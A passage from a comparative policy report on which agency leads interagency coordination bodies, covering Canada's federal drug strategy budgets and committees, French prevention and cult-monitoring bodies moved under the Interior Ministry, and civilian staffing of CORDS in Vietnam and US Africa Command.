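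Politicians, including the prime minister, had given the impression that the new strategy invested heavily in prevention and treatment, which were reported to receive two thirds of its $64 million in new money. In the second audit, *Canada's new federal 'National Anti-Drug Strategy'*, Debeck, Wood and colleagues (2009) also counted departments' existing funding and found that the new money barely changed how the total was divided. The 2004–05 figures support this. If departments had spent all $64 million in one year, with a third going to enforcement, enforcement's share would have fallen only from 74 to 68 per cent.

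*Improving community health and safety in Canada through evidence-based policies* (Wood, McKinnon and colleagues, 2012) cites the Auditor General's 2001 finding that enforcement took $426 million of $454 million. Health Canada's *Horizontal Evaluation of the Canadian Drugs and Substances Strategy* (2023) provides the figures for the years after Health regained the lead.

| Period | Lead | Enforcement | Treatment | Prevention | Harm reduction |
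|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 estimate | Health | 93.8% | – | – | – |
| 2004–05 | Health | 73% | 14% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| After the 2007 launch | Justice | 70% | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| 2017–22 | Health | 58% | 13% | 18% | 8% |

Enforcement already received most of the money before Justice replaced Health as leader, and it still did after Health returned. The small changes between rows mean little, since the auditors and departments did not all count the same things. There is no sign that Justice's arrival shifted the budget towards enforcement. Even harm reduction kept about the same small share after it stopped being a pillar.

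These are also federal budgets, and in Canada the provinces pay for most health care. The federal shares leave out provincial spending on clinics and treatment centres, and the cost of provincial and city police, so they can't show how the country as a whole divided its public spending on drugs.

The 58 per cent for 2017–22 covers all spending on enforcement, whichever department did it. Health Canada spent about $155 million of the $433 million. It licenses companies that handle controlled substances, inspects pharmacies and analyses the drugs that police seize. In one case it helped to identify a pharmacy in Hamilton, Ontario, that had diverted more than 400,000 doses of narcotics, and the RCMP then laid 15 criminal charges. Sorted by department, the same budget shows that the health bodies and the Indigenous services department together spent 58 per cent of the total. Someone could therefore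 use the same accounts to argue that either side had the larger share.

Agencies had planned to spend less than half of the total, about 44 per cent, on enforcement. The prosecution service then spent nearly three times its planned amount. The evaluators attributed this to more complicated cases, which resulted partly from increased funding for police forces across the country. Prosecutors can't easily turn down this work, and a health department leading the strategy can't stop the police from creating it. Social services on London estates in the 1980s had the same problem when police operations filled their caseload.

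Health Canada also spent about $60 million more than planned on enforcement and roughly $30 million less than planned under the other pillars. This is odd for the department that led a public health strategy, although some of the shortfall may be an accounting effect, since the government moved part of the strategy's money into a separate opioid initiative in 2018.

### How the committees worked

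Each lead department evaluated the strategy it was running, so the evaluators had some reason to be lenient. Both evaluations were still fairly critical of the committees.

Under Justice, a steering committee of assistant deputy ministers, the second-highest rank of civil servant in a department, oversaw four working groups. Justice chaired the committee and the groups on policy and on communications. Health chaired the group on prevention and treatment, and Public Safety, the department responsible for policing and the border, chaired the one on enforcement. The Department of Justice Canada reported that some partners did not support the transfer of the lead at first, because they were used to Health leading and Justice had little experience of running large joint programmes. The evaluators considered the matter settled by 2009. Justice had no power to compel its partners and had to rely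 on persuasion.

Between the launch in October 2007 and September 2009, Health's prevention and treatment group met four times, about a third of the meetings expected under its two-month schedule. The enforcement group was supposed to meet twice a year and met three times, about three quarters of the expected number.

This isn't strong evidence that a welfare agency lost interest under a justice lead. Health chaired the group that fell behind, so its partners could have complained about Health's neglect as easily as Health could have complained about being sidelined. The communications group, which Justice chaired, was meant to meet every two weeks at first but had met only twice, although lower-ranking staff met regularly. The number of meetings also doesn't show which departments attended. The evaluators doubted that more meetings would have helped, since people mostly used them to report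 on their own work. When the RCMP wanted operational help with synthetic drugs in 2009, it organised a separate initiative that included Health Canada and the environment department, which was not a partner in the strategy.

Grant recipients seem to have paid limited attention to the change of lead. The 2007 strategy was about illicit drugs, while the earlier one had covered substance use in general. Yet a study of 118 prevention and treatment projects found that 52 per cent dealt with substance use in general and 47 per cent with illicit drugs. Provincial governments continued to support harm reduction. Maclean's obtained a draft of a later Justice evaluation and reported in *Drug money* that it showed widespread misgivings about the strategy among federal officials, police, academics and the funded groups.

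The committees did no better after Health took back the lead. In 2017 Health created a secretariat and a new set of committees that included all relevant departments, even those the strategy didn't fund. By the time of the 2023 evaluation, the top committee was on hold because its members already sat on a similar committee on opioids. Most of the working groups had not met for years, and the one on research had never started. Some officials knew they had belonged to a committee but didn't know whether it still existed.

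Many of the people Health Canada's evaluators interviewed thought that relations between departments were good. But partners said that Health Canada used the meetings mostly to present information, leaving too little time to discuss priorities or other approaches. They also wanted the papers earlier so that they could brief their own departments. Provan and Kenis would expect this sort of passivity around a lead organisation. It appeared under both Health and Justice, so a group that stops meeting isn't evidence that a coercive agency is in charge. The groups on supply reduction and on demand and harm reduction both belonged to this neglected level, so the lapse affected both sides.

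Health Canada promised to re-establish the committees by the end of November 2023. Under the same action plan, the RCMP was to set up an "illegal drug fusion center", where police would share information with academics, companies and agencies outside law enforcement. If it worked as planned, the police-run center would do some of the coordination on drug supply within a strategy that Health led.

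### Why the lead moved

A change of government is the best explanation for both transfers. The Conservatives won power in early 2006 and announced the National Anti-Drug Strategy the following year, presenting it as an election commitment. The Liberals, who held different views, won in October 2015 and returned the lead to Health fourteen months later, as the political explanation would predict. *Harm reduction in name, but not substance* describes Canadian support for harm reduction as rising and falling with the "prevailing political winds". The Netherlands also moved a similar lead away from criminal justice, from prosecutors to municipalities.

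Unequal resources explain the timing poorly. If the lead went to whoever had the most money, the enforcement agencies should have held it in 2001, when they received nearly all the money but Health was in charge. Justice took over after enforcement's share had apparently fallen. Justice was also not a well-funded member. Between 2017 and 2022, the only period with a full breakdown by department, it spent $27 million, compared with about $94 million for the RCMP and $300 million for Health Canada. Resource dependence could still explain the change if the critical resource was something other than money, such as control over criminal law, but Justice already had that control throughout the years when Health led.

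Competence explains the first transfer even less well, because Justice had to learn the job after taking it over. It is a more plausible explanation for the second. Overdose deaths were rising in 2016, many of them involving the synthetic opioid fentanyl, and the Government of Canada (2016) gave the record number of deaths as a reason for the new strategy. This crisis favoured the health department, so a drug crisis does not always lead to police control; the outcome depends on what people think the emergency is. If ministers had talked mainly about organised crime in 2016, the same deaths could have been an argument for keeping Justice in charge.

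The courts probably had less influence on which department led the strategy. Insite, a Vancouver clinic where people inject their own drugs under supervision, needed an exemption from federal drug law. O'Neill reported in *Federal drug strategy flawed* that, before the 2007 strategy, researchers complained that the government was making extraordinary demands on Insite to prove that it worked. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada ordered the federal health minister to grant the exemption. The ruling protected a harm reduction service after the strategy had dropped its harm reduction pillar, and it may have made that omission harder to defend. But Justice kept the lead for another five years.

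The order was addressed to the health minister because that office kept the power to grant exemptions while Justice led the strategy. It was therefore the health minister who resisted Insite. A government that opposes harm reduction can act through a health department, so giving Justice the lead was not necessary for that policy.

Opioid deaths rose after Health returned to the lead, from about 2,800 in 2016 to about 7,900 in 2021. Health Canada's evaluators attributed much of the later rise to the pandemic, when more people used drugs alone and the supply became more toxic. These figures don't show whether Justice would have done better or worse.

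### The fentanyl czar

In 2025 the government appointed Kevin Brosseau as Commissioner of Canada's Fight Against Fentanyl, usually called the fentanyl czar. Western Standard's *Fentanyl seizures plunge despite czar’s claims of progress at border* recounts that President Trump had threatened a 25 per cent tariff on Canadian goods, partly over fentanyl smuggling. Securitisation theory fits this episode much better than it fits 2007, because the appointment followed an outside shock that concerned the border and relations with the United States rather than the number of Canadians dying.

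The new money went mainly to enforcement. The *Pre Budget Submission* (2025) of the Canadian Drug Policy Coalition, which wants a health-based policy, criticises a $1.3 billion border plan. The plan includes $200 million for gathering and sharing intelligence and $78.7 million for two drug analysis laboratories. Its total is more than the drug strategy spent in the five years to 2022, though border security covers much more than drugs.

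Brosseau told the Senate's national security committee in February 2026 that enforcement must address both supply and demand, and that Canada had made significant progress. The border agency's seizures of chemicals used to make fentanyl rose from 5,188 litres and kilograms in 2024 to 6,715 in 2025, but they had been 20,777 in 2021. Falling seizures could mean smugglers are bringing in less or officers are finding less, so neither he nor his critics can prove much with these numbers.

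Health Canada still leads the drug strategy. It issued the current version in 2023, and in June 2026 the health minister, the chief public health officer, the Indigenous services minister and Brosseau presented the government's work on overdoses together. Health Canada's *National overdose deaths decline and federal response expands* (2026) reports that two health programmes gave $145 million to 180 organisations over the previous year. It also calls harm reduction crucial and credits the border plan with helping to detect drugs.

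Brosseau's appointment could become a case of replacement, in which Health keeps the committees while decisions about drugs move to the commissioner and the border agencies. That hasn't clearly happened yet, since Health's programmes continue and Brosseau appears with the health minister rather than in her place. His title and $286,000 salary don't show what he can decide. Better evidence of replacement would be a change in who chairs the deputy ministers' task force, which sits above the strategy's other committees, or a rule that Health Canada needs his agreement before it spends its own drug budget.

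## French interministerial bodies on delinquency and cults under the Interior Ministry

The French Interior Ministry has taken charge of two interministerial bodies whose work is partly social: the committee on preventing delinquency, which in French covers most ordinary crime, and MIVILUDES, the mission on cults. Both subjects used to come under the prime minister. The ministry had housed the committee's secretariat for fourteen years when it received MIVILUDES in 2020. By contrast, Canada's Justice Department lost the lead on drugs after nine years.

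### Mayors and the council of 1983

In May 1982 the prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, suggested a national committee on prevention, and a commission of mayors, the Commission des maires sur la sécurité, worked out the details. The commission became known by the name of Gilbert Bonnemaison, mayor of Épinay. Its report, *Face à la délinquance*, traced crime to causes such as bad housing, unemployment and failure at school. The mayors thought that more police officers and prison places would not be enough on their own. Mauroy later said, in a text kept by the Ville de Lille, that the main aim had been to treat delinquency as a social problem.

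The mayors proposed an 80-member council chaired by the prime minister or a minister acting for him. Mayors would have 35 seats and ministries 15. Interior, Justice and Defence would each have one of the ministry seats, and most of the other 12 would go to ministries for areas such as family, housing and employment.

The mayors complained that some families had about ten social workers from different services, none of whom knew what the others were doing. They wanted elected officials, not welfare agencies, to lead the coordination of social services and the police. The Interior Ministry's later gain in influence therefore came mainly at the expense of mayors and the prime minister's office.

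A decree of 8 June 1983 created the Conseil national de prévention de la délinquance, and Bonnemaison was its vice-president by 1984, according to FranceArchives' *Conseil national de prévention de la délinquance*. Schwint, Méric and colleagues (1987) reported in *Proposition de loi tendant à créer un Conseil national de prévention* that about 400 towns had their own councils by 1987. The prime minister's budget funded the national council from 1986, but no government had set up the separate fund that the mayors wanted. Schwint and his fellow Socialist senators proposed to create this fund with a tax on theft and car insurance, and wanted the council to take over the Interior Ministry's crime statistics.

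Meanwhile, the police were organising their own prevention work. In *Question écrite n° 35958*, the deputy Philippe Puaud asked the interior minister in 1988 about a new police department for prevention, and complained that the council's funding had fallen sharply since 1986. The ministry replied that a police commissioner ran the department with one official seconded from the Justice Ministry, and that it was negotiating for a teacher from the Education Ministry. It denied that the council had lost money, citing a budget increase from 42.2 million francs in 1987 to 45.5 million in 1988, but it gave no figure for 1986, the year from which Puaud had measured the fall.

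The ministry promised to work within the council's programme, and the council was still active enough to sign 204 contracts with towns in 1987, although a police department borrowing a teacher does look a little like the start of replacing the council.

### The committee of 2006

By 2006 the Conseil national des villes, an advisory body on urban policy, had succeeded the council. In its opinion on the Interior Ministry's plans, *Plan "prévention de la délinquance"* (2006), its members recalled that they had repeatedly asked the minister for cities not to neglect delinquency prevention. One appeal came in March 2003, nearly three years before the Interior Ministry obtained the secretariat. This is the best French evidence that a social ministry lost interest before the lead changed, but it is thin, because the Conseil had its own stake in the subject and its appeals don't prove that the minister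 had given up.

*Décret n°2006-52 du 17 janvier 2006* (Journal officiel, 2006), which founded the new committee, kept the prime minister as chair but put the secretary general under the interior minister.

| | Council of 1983 | Committee of 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Prime minister or a delegated minister, as the mayors proposed | Prime minister or, by delegation, the interior minister |
| Members | Mayors, ministries, parliamentarians, unions and associations, as the mayors proposed | Interior, Defence, Justice, social cohesion, education, health, youth, transport, overseas territories |
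| Preparation of its work | Vice-president and executive bureau | Secretary general under the interior minister |
| Money | Prime minister's budget from 1986 | Fund run by the social cohesion agency from 2007 |

Welfare ministries held four of the committee's nine seats and enforcement ministries at most three, so the decree did not exclude the welfare ministries. Mayors had no seats on the committee, but they gained influence locally. According to a report by the Inspection générale, an earlier decree, of July 2002, had made them chairs of new local councils on security and prevention.

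The committee's secretariat mattered more than which ministries had seats on it. The committee first met on 20 January 2006, three days after the prime minister signed the decree, and approved a prevention plan and the outline of a bill that the Interior Ministry had drafted. Three days is far too short to write a national plan, so the ministry must have done most of the work before the other ministries had a committee. Opponents proposed two amendments. In *Amendement n° 599*, Adam (2006) argued that a policy involving so many ministries needed a coordinator who answered directly to the prime minister. The second, also published by the Assemblée nationale, would have attached the secretary general to the prime minister. Neither changed the arrangement. The committee's fourth report to Parliament, the CIPD's *La politique de prévention de la délinquance en 2009 et en 2010* (2011), still gives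 the secretariat's address as Place Beauvau, the Interior Ministry's headquarters.

The prime minister's role as chair was more than a formality, though. François Fillon convened the committee himself in June 2009 and ordered an evaluation of the 2007 law on delinquency prevention. The communiqué in CNAPE's *Comité de prévention de la délinquance* (2009) lists the minister responsible for labour and social relations among those present. At least one minister with a social portfolio therefore still attended in person three years after the Interior Ministry took over the secretariat.

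Under the Journal officiel's *Décret no 2007-1048 du 26 juin 2007* (2007), the national agency for social cohesion, rather than the ministry, initially managed the prevention fund, and prefects, who represent the state in each department, spent it. But the committee set the criteria for dividing the fund among departments, and the agency had to apply them and report its spending to the secretary general every quarter. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, the agency controlled an important resource but had little discretion over who received it, so it had less influence than its management of the fund would suggest.

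The secretariat counts as an office in its own right under the rule used here for Homeland Security. It writes plans and reports and cannot arrest anyone. But its head works for the minister in charge of the police, so it is reasonable to call this a coercive lead, though a weaker one than having a police chief as chair.

### Why the secretariat went to Interior and stayed there

The 2006 committee may have been a response to a crisis, since the decree came about two months after young people rioted in the suburbs in November 2005. It may also reflect the government's political choice. Body-Gendrot and Duprez (2002), in *Las políticas de seguridad y de prevención en Francia*, date the high point of French prevention to the left's arrival in power in the 1980s, while a government of the right created the committee. The two explanations are hard to separate because the riots gave the interior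 minister a reason to do what he may have wanted to do anyway.

The left governed from 2012 to 2017 and kept the secretariat at Interior, whereas Canada's Liberals moved the drug strategy back when they governed, so party politics can't be the whole explanation. The committee added radicalisation to its title after the attacks of January and November 2015, according to a report it made to Parliament under its new abbreviation, CIPDR. The attacks gave the Interior Ministry more work in a field it already led, so they can't explain how it came to lead.

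Members of the Conseil national des villes found parts of the 2006 plan satisfactory and agreed that mayors should coordinate local prevention. They also accepted that professionals working on the same task could share named information, as long as they shared only what the task required. This goes against the expectation that bodies on the social side will refuse to share names, although members were divided over whether mayors should receive files on individuals. Their larger complaint was that France needed a law on mental health more urgently than one on delinquency.

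The mayors of 1983 treated housing and schooling as central to preventing delinquency. The government openly changed that purpose in 2006, when it told a deputy, in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, that delinquency prevention was a policy in its own right and could not be confused with social prevention. The national strategy published by the Préfecture de la Lozère describes how prevention moved from educational and social work with broad groups towards video surveillance, and then towards people at particular risk of offending or reoffending.

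Some of the older approach survives. One of the three priorities in SG-CIPDR's *Stratégie nationale de prévention de la délinquance 2026-2030* (2026) is continuous prevention from childhood to adulthood, and the foreword includes an appeal to parents and teachers to take part. The secretariat under Interior may have narrowed the policy without abandoning its social side. Comparing the fund's current spending on cameras and on youth workers would be a better test.

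### MIVILUDES under the prime minister

MIVILUDES was originally structured to keep any one ministry from dominating it. Religion.info reported in 2002 that a president appointed by decree would work with an executive committee of ministry representatives and an advisory council from civil society. According to the Assemblée nationale, the prime minister assured a deputy that the new mission would have as many permanent staff as its predecessor.

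Health was the largest subject of requests to the mission in 2015, at 39 per cent, according to AP-HP's *Rapport 2015 de la Mission interministérielle de vigilance et de lutte* (2016). A typical case might be a family worried about a healer who has persuaded a cancer patient to stop treatment. From April 2014 the mission also trained officials to recognise jihadist radicalisation, according to Le Quotidien du médecin's *Dérives sectaires : la Miviludes va être rattachée au ministère de l'Intérieur*. Miviludes reported that the delinquency committee's secretary general and the ministry for social affairs and health had both asked for such training, so a welfare ministry had helped to bring the mission into security work.

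The Court of Audit reviewed the mission's accounts for 2009 to 2015 and sent the government its conclusions in May 2017. *La Cour des comptes prescrit une réforme de la Miviludes*, in Le Quotidien du médecin, reports that the budget was under half a million euros and had fallen considerably over ten years. The auditors took this as a sign that the mission's standing with the ministries had weakened. They called its organisation "heavy and confused" and proposed merging its two councils and reducing the number of members. They also asked whether the mission, which now worked on radicalisation, should move from the prime minister to the Interior Ministry, but accepted that it could stay if the government redefined its role.

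The government's general secretariat rejected the move at the time. It argued that cults cause physical, psychological and financial harm and break up families, so the policy should remain interministerial and under the prime minister. Serge Blisko, a general practitioner and the mission's president since 2012, agreed. He pointed out that 40 per cent of the reports the mission handled concerned health, and feared that a transfer to the Interior Ministry would make it harder for the mission to combine different kinds of expertise.

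Blisko's post as president was still empty almost two years after he left, when the government transferred the mission to the Interior Ministry. Le Quotidien du médecin's *Le rattachement de la Miviludes au ministère de l'Intérieur inquiète des acteurs* describes the mission as somewhat neglected during that time. Filling the post required a decree, so the long vacancy was a failure at the centre of government, and the welfare ministries couldn't have ended it by sending more staff.

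### The transfer of 2020

The government announced the move in October 2019 and first planned it for January 2020. The decree came on 15 July, and the staff moved in September. By then ministers were claiming more support from the Court's letter than their predecessors had. In one reply published by the Assemblée nationale, they told deputies that the Court had "recommended" attaching the mission to Interior to make it more operational. In another, they wrote that the Court had "suggested" this, which is closer to the question the auditors had asked.

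Ministers also argued on administrative grounds that part of the mission's work now overlapped with that of the delinquency secretariat, which had not existed in 2002. Another reply from the Assemblée nationale shows that they wanted the two bodies to work closely together, while conceding that their fields did not overlap completely. The argument about overlap was fair, since both bodies were already training officials to recognise radicalisation.

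Deputies worried about the families and victims who had relied on the mission. According to the Assemblée nationale, one deputy asked the government to justify each of five post cuts linked to the merger, and asked whether the website would stay online and whether the new secretariat would be competent to use the mission's archives. Five posts would be a heavy loss for a mission with such a small budget.

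After the move, the government replied that it had kept every adviser's post. The Assemblée nationale reports that these included the posts of officials seconded from the police, the gendarmerie, Justice, Health and Solidarity, Education, and Economy and Finance. Both accounts may be true if the five posts belonged to support staff or the government abandoned the cuts. But ministers were defending their own decision, and a post can stay on the list while vacant. Another deputy later criticised the transfer's effects on the mission's organisation and budget in a question recorded by the Assemblée nationale.

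### Which came first

MIVILUDES's budget fell for about a decade before its president left, and the lead changed nearly two years after that. Provan and Kenis would expect some loss of effort before one organisation takes over, and the Court's remark about the mission's standing with the ministries fits this. But the auditors were writing about the ministries in general, and nothing in their finding suggests that Health or Education cut its support more than Interior did, which the first part of the hypothesis requires.

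The staffing evidence suggests a different order of events. The five disputed job cuts were part of the merger that came with the transfer, so they can't have caused it. According to the government, the advisers from Health, Education and Justice never left. Unless a count of the people in those posts shows otherwise, the Interior Ministry took over the lead of MIVILUDES without the welfare members leaving, and the body's decline before 2020 was mostly due to lack of money and neglect by the prime minister's office.

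The move also looks more like an administrative merger than the 2006 delinquency reform did. A merger meant to save posts should leave an organisation's tasks unchanged while it shares offices and support staff with another. MIVILUDES kept its tasks and moved into the secretariat's premises. A change of purpose would be visible in its work, for example if advisers spent less time on healers and more on jihadist recruitment.

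That shift had begun six years before the transfer, but it had not displaced health. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the mission was receiving about 2,500 reports a year in 2020, and 40 per cent still concerned health, almost the same share as in 2015. These figures cover only what the public reported, and managers at Interior could still change how the staff responded. If the Health Ministry's adviser was handling fewer medical cases a few years later while the public reported just as many, the merger would have changed the mission's purpose without any new decree.

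## Civilian agencies under military command in Vietnam and at US Africa Command

When the French Interior Ministry took over MIVILUDES, the advisers from Health and Education kept their posts. The United States went much further in Vietnam in 1967 by putting civilian aid officials in a general's chain of command. Forty years later, it planned for civilian departments to fill a quarter of the posts at the new US Africa Command, but they filled very few.

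In both cases, civilians joined a military organisation and worked under its commander, so neither is a coordination body in the strict sense, although the civilians' home departments kept their own budgets and chose whom to send. If military command drives civilians out or silences them, the effect should be visible in these two cases.

### A civilian office that lasted five months

Pacification was the American term for winning the South Vietnamese countryside back from the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, by guarding villages, restoring local government and supporting projects such as schools, clinics and roads. For years nobody was in charge of it. Komer (1972), in *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing*, a study for the research organisation RAND, describes it as "everybody's business and nobody's". The Agency for International Development (USAID), the CIA and the US Information Agency each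 had their own programmes and advisers, while the army advised the Vietnamese forces.

In spring 1965 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the armed services, proposed that the US military command in Saigon take over much of the aid agency's rural work. The civilian agencies objected strongly, and Ambassador Maxwell Taylor, a retired general, vetoed the proposal.

*Pentagon Papers Part IV C 8*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, connects the later reorganisations to three conferences. After the Honolulu conference in February 1966, Deputy Ambassador William Porter received broad authority over the civilian agencies. After the Manila conference, he had to combine the operations of the aid agency, the CIA and the Information Agency in an Office of Civil Operations, which opened that December. President Johnson revealed the next step at Guam in March 1967,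 according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Civil Operations and Revolutionary Development Support (CORDS)*. In May the military command took over Porter's office and merged it with its own pacification staff to form CORDS.

The Foreign Service Journal (2015), a magazine for American diplomats, counts Porter's office as a failure, although five months was hardly long enough to tell. Komer's more specific criticism is that the office brought together only the civilian agencies, while the military controlled most of the forces and resources in the country. A clinic could not stay open in a village that the Viet Cong could enter at night, and Porter had no troops to keep them out.

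Funding was just as unequal. Komer cites a rough Pentagon estimate for fiscal 1968 of almost $14 billion for bombing and offensive operations, and $850 million for pacification, development and repairing war damage. One per cent of the larger sum would have increased the smaller one by about a sixth, so a pacification programme could gain a lot from being inside the military.

This is close to the reasoning of resource dependence theory, except that Komer uses it to justify military leadership. It doesn't explain the timing of the change, because the military already had more resources than the civilian agencies when Porter was in charge. Komer attributes the change to Washington's growing frustration with the American mission in Saigon. The president had to order it because the civilian agencies were opposed and the generals were unenthusiastic about the extra work. The military's resources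 therefore best explain why it was given the lead, but a government decision best explains when.

In his study, Komer was judging his own proposal and performance. He was Johnson's special assistant for pacification at the time of the transfer, and the Foreign Service Journal reports that he won a "pitched interagency battle" in Washington over it. He then went to Saigon to run CORDS. He admits in the preface that he can hardly avoid "a somewhat parochial view".

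The transfer clearly moved the lead from a civilian office to a coercive agency. None of these accounts describes an agency leaving Porter's office beforehand, so departures probably did not cause the transfer.

### Soldiers working for civilians

CORDS mixed soldiers and civilians at every level. Komer, who held the rank of ambassador, served as a deputy directly under General William Westmoreland, the commander of US forces. He thought he might be the first American of that rank to hold an operational post under military command, rather than just giving political advice. A civilian ran the headquarters staff section, with a general as his deputy. Four regional deputies served under the American corps commanders, and joint teams advised Vietnamese officials in all 44 provinces and 250 districts.

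Soldiers and civilians also wrote each other's efficiency reports. An aid official who led one provincial team might assess an army major, while in the next province a colonel assessed an aid official. Because an officer's promotion depended partly on these reports, he had a practical reason to listen to the civilian who wrote his.

In May 1967 CORDS had about 4,000 military advisers and 830 civilian ones. Yet Komer argues that putting pacification under the military "paradoxically" gave American civilians more influence over it than they had ever had.

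The best evidence of civilian influence, stronger than job titles, is the number of military advisers CORDS was able to request. In mid-1967 the military command requested 2,577 more military advisers, of whom CORDS wanted 2,331 to help train the local militias that guarded villages. CORDS, which had a civilian head, was asking for nearly three times as many soldiers as it had civilians. By 1969 about 6,500 of the army's advisers in Vietnam worked for it.

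But not all of the 830 civilians came from welfare agencies. Some came from the CIA, which this report counts as a coercive agency. Komer had started as a CIA analyst before he worked in the White House (The American Interest, 2006). His seniority shows that the generals did not run pacification alone, but not that aid workers' ideas about the job prevailed.

The programme's priorities give mixed evidence on that. CORDS first concentrated on the local militias, because Komer thought nothing else could last in a village without protection. It also supported Phoenix, South Vietnam's programme to dismantle the Viet Cong's underground organisation, and about 400 American military advisers eventually worked on it. Welfare work had a lower priority at first, but the same managers oversaw refugee care, schools and health work. From 1969 the emphasis moved gradually towards local elections and village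 development, though South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, made that change.

Komer also described CORDS as the person who had run it. Kerr, the social worker seconded to a police-led team in New Zealand, was much more junior and gave a far less favorable account of her team. An aid official in a CORDS district team who thought villagers connected the clinic with Phoenix might have agreed with her.

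Komer calls pacification at best a "qualified success" and, according to The American Interest, concluded that progress had come too late. A 2006 piece in The Foreign Service Journal argued that CORDS had failed in its mission but still offered a lesson in getting agencies to work together, and that the military's regional commands should become interagency organisations along similar lines. Within a year the US government announced Africa Command, which was intended to be interagency to some extent.

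### Africa Command's missing civilians

US Africa Command (AFRICOM) directs American military activity in every African country except Egypt. When President Bush ordered its creation in February 2007, the Pentagon expected other departments to supply about a quarter of the headquarters staff, or roughly 125 of 500 to 600 people. GAO's *Defense Management* (2009) reports that planners later reduced this to 52 posts, or 4 per cent of a headquarters that had grown to 1,356. When the command became fully independent on 1 October 2008, 13 of the 52 posts were filled.

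The start was better than the count of 13 suggests. The 52 posts were a goal for fiscal year 2009, which began on the day of the count. GAO had testified in July that the Pentagon planned to have 13 people from other agencies in place by October, and it did. The Pentagon had also filled only 48 per cent of the posts for its own civilians, compared with 98 per cent of the military ones. Objections to military command can't explain those civilian vacancies, because the people who would fill them already worked for the Defense Department or had applied to. The new headquarters in Germany was probably slow to hire civilians of any kind.

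The numbers stayed low after the command had had time to recruit. GAO's *Defense Management* (2010) lists the outside staff at both dates:

| Home agency | October 2008 | June 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | 2 | 5 |
| USAID | 2 | 2 |
| Homeland Security | 3 | 6 |
| Justice Department | 0 | 3 |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 3 | 4 |
| National Security Agency | 0 | 4 |
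| Treasury | 2 | 2 |
| Commerce | 1 | 0 |
| Energy | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 27 |
| Share of headquarters staff | 1% | 2% |

By June 2010 the command had about half of the 52 people and no longer had a target. A July 2011 speech, reposted on the blog Shimron Letters (2011), mentions four seconded State Department employees and five more on the way, but a reposted speech is weak evidence. AFRICOM's *Interagency Staff* page gives a figure of over 30 people from more than ten agencies. The page is undated, and AFRICOM was already giving the same figure in October 2016, so the number may be long out of date.

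The total rose by 14 between 2008 and 2010, and Homeland Security, Justice and the two intelligence bodies accounted for 11 of the increase. USAID, the closest to a welfare agency on the list, had two people in both years. This weakly supports the first part of the hypothesis, that welfare members take part less than coercive ones. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, and Homeland Security's staff included an official from airport security, so the label "coercive" doesn't fit them all equally well. USAID also told GAO that it had met its personnel requirement, which would mean the command had asked it for no more than two people.

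The outside staff were few but often senior. One of the commander's two deputies was a State Department official of ambassador's rank, who directed work on health, humanitarian aid and disaster response. He had the rank to speak for civilian interests, so his membership was more than nominal, but he had very few civilian colleagues to follow up on what he said.

### No spare officers

In 2008, the Pentagon asked the State Department for 13 mid-level staff for US Africa Command, in addition to the two senior people State had already sent. The Pentagon had decided on the posts before asking for State's views. State was short of a quarter of the mid-level staff it needed, and its officials told GAO that they probably couldn't fill the posts.

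A small service that is already short of people has nobody to spare, even if the borrower pays for them. If a State Department office has four mid-level posts but only three officers, sending one to AFRICOM's headquarters in Stuttgart leaves two people to do the work of four. The Pentagon had agreed to pay the salaries and expenses of everyone it borrowed, so the office would lose no money. But it can't use that money to hire an experienced replacement the next month, because a diplomat takes ten years to gain the experience the job requires.

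Even the Army expected trouble finding officers of the right rank for its own Africa headquarters, because operations elsewhere needed them. The Army could order people to go, but the Defense Department could not compel a civilian department to send anyone.

Command officials told GAO in 2010 that staff from other departments also had little career incentive to come, since a posting at a military headquarters did not help them advance in their own departments. According to AFRICOM, General Carter Ham, a later commander, acknowledged that budget constraints had kept other agencies from sending as many people as planned, so they sent a smaller group of senior people instead. Lack of money also kept some State officials from attending planning events, presumably because the Pentagon's offer to pay for borrowed staff didn't cover all travel by other officials.

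The command did not always make good use of the officials who did come. One from the Transportation Security Administration had to choose his own department within the command because nobody had assigned him one. Another was in a department unrelated to his skills and arranged his own transfer. Others said they often had to insert themselves into meetings to have any influence. At one annual planning conference, the command presented exercises it had already designed, and an official said the embassies' role was to tell the command which ones they didn't have the resources to support. A civilian agency with few people to spare would have good reason to keep them at home if the command used them this way.

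A different approach worked better in Natural Fire 10, an exercise in Uganda that included planning for an influenza pandemic. The Pentagon and USAID signed an agreement before planning started, and USAID joined the first discussions and paid for civilians to attend. GAO found that the civilian agencies received the exercise well. USAID also had something to teach the soldiers about pandemics, much as social services in English crime partnerships took a stronger lead when the subject was young people.

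### Telling an objection from a shortage

Many civilians objected to the command. Some State officials feared that it would come to lead all American work in Africa, where embassies are supposed to lead decisions on everything short of combat. Others at State and USAID thought it would militarise foreign policy. Aid charities worried that their staff would be in danger if people confused them with the military. Government Executive's *Africa Command has trouble filling key civilian slots* (2008) reported that witnesses at a House hearing in July 2008 mentioned Pentagon encroachment, a lack of civilian resources and incompatible personnel systems.

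An agency may leave a post empty because it objects to the body or because it lacks staff, and a vacancy alone doesn't show which. The two problems need different remedies. A government can answer an objection by changing what the body does or who leads it, but neither change would give the State Department another mid-level officer. A legal duty to take part would fill the post in Stuttgart, though it would probably leave another post vacant elsewhere.

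An agency's stated motives are poor evidence, since "we have no one to send" is also a polite way to refuse. How it behaves when taking part requires few staff is better evidence. In the summer of 2008, representatives of 16 agencies attended a series of workshops on the command's main plan for Africa. An agency that was short of staff could spare someone for a few days, but one that rejected the command on principle would have had reason to stay away. The State Department was also looking into ways to contribute through technology without moving people to Stuttgart. Both facts suggest a shortage of staff rather than opposition to the command, although an agency that distrusts a body may also attend its meetings to keep an eye on it.

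The objection was probably not the main obstacle, because the number of staff from other agencies barely grew once it weakened. After the early complaints, the Pentagon stopped presenting AFRICOM as a command for the whole government and emphasised traditional military work, such as exercises with African forces. State and USAID officials told GAO in 2010 that cooperation had improved. Brown, a senior diplomat who had observed the command from inside and outside, wrote after its first five years that it had dealt with most of the concerns of other US agencies. Yet the number of staff from those agencies rose only from 27 in 2010 to just over 30 by 2016.

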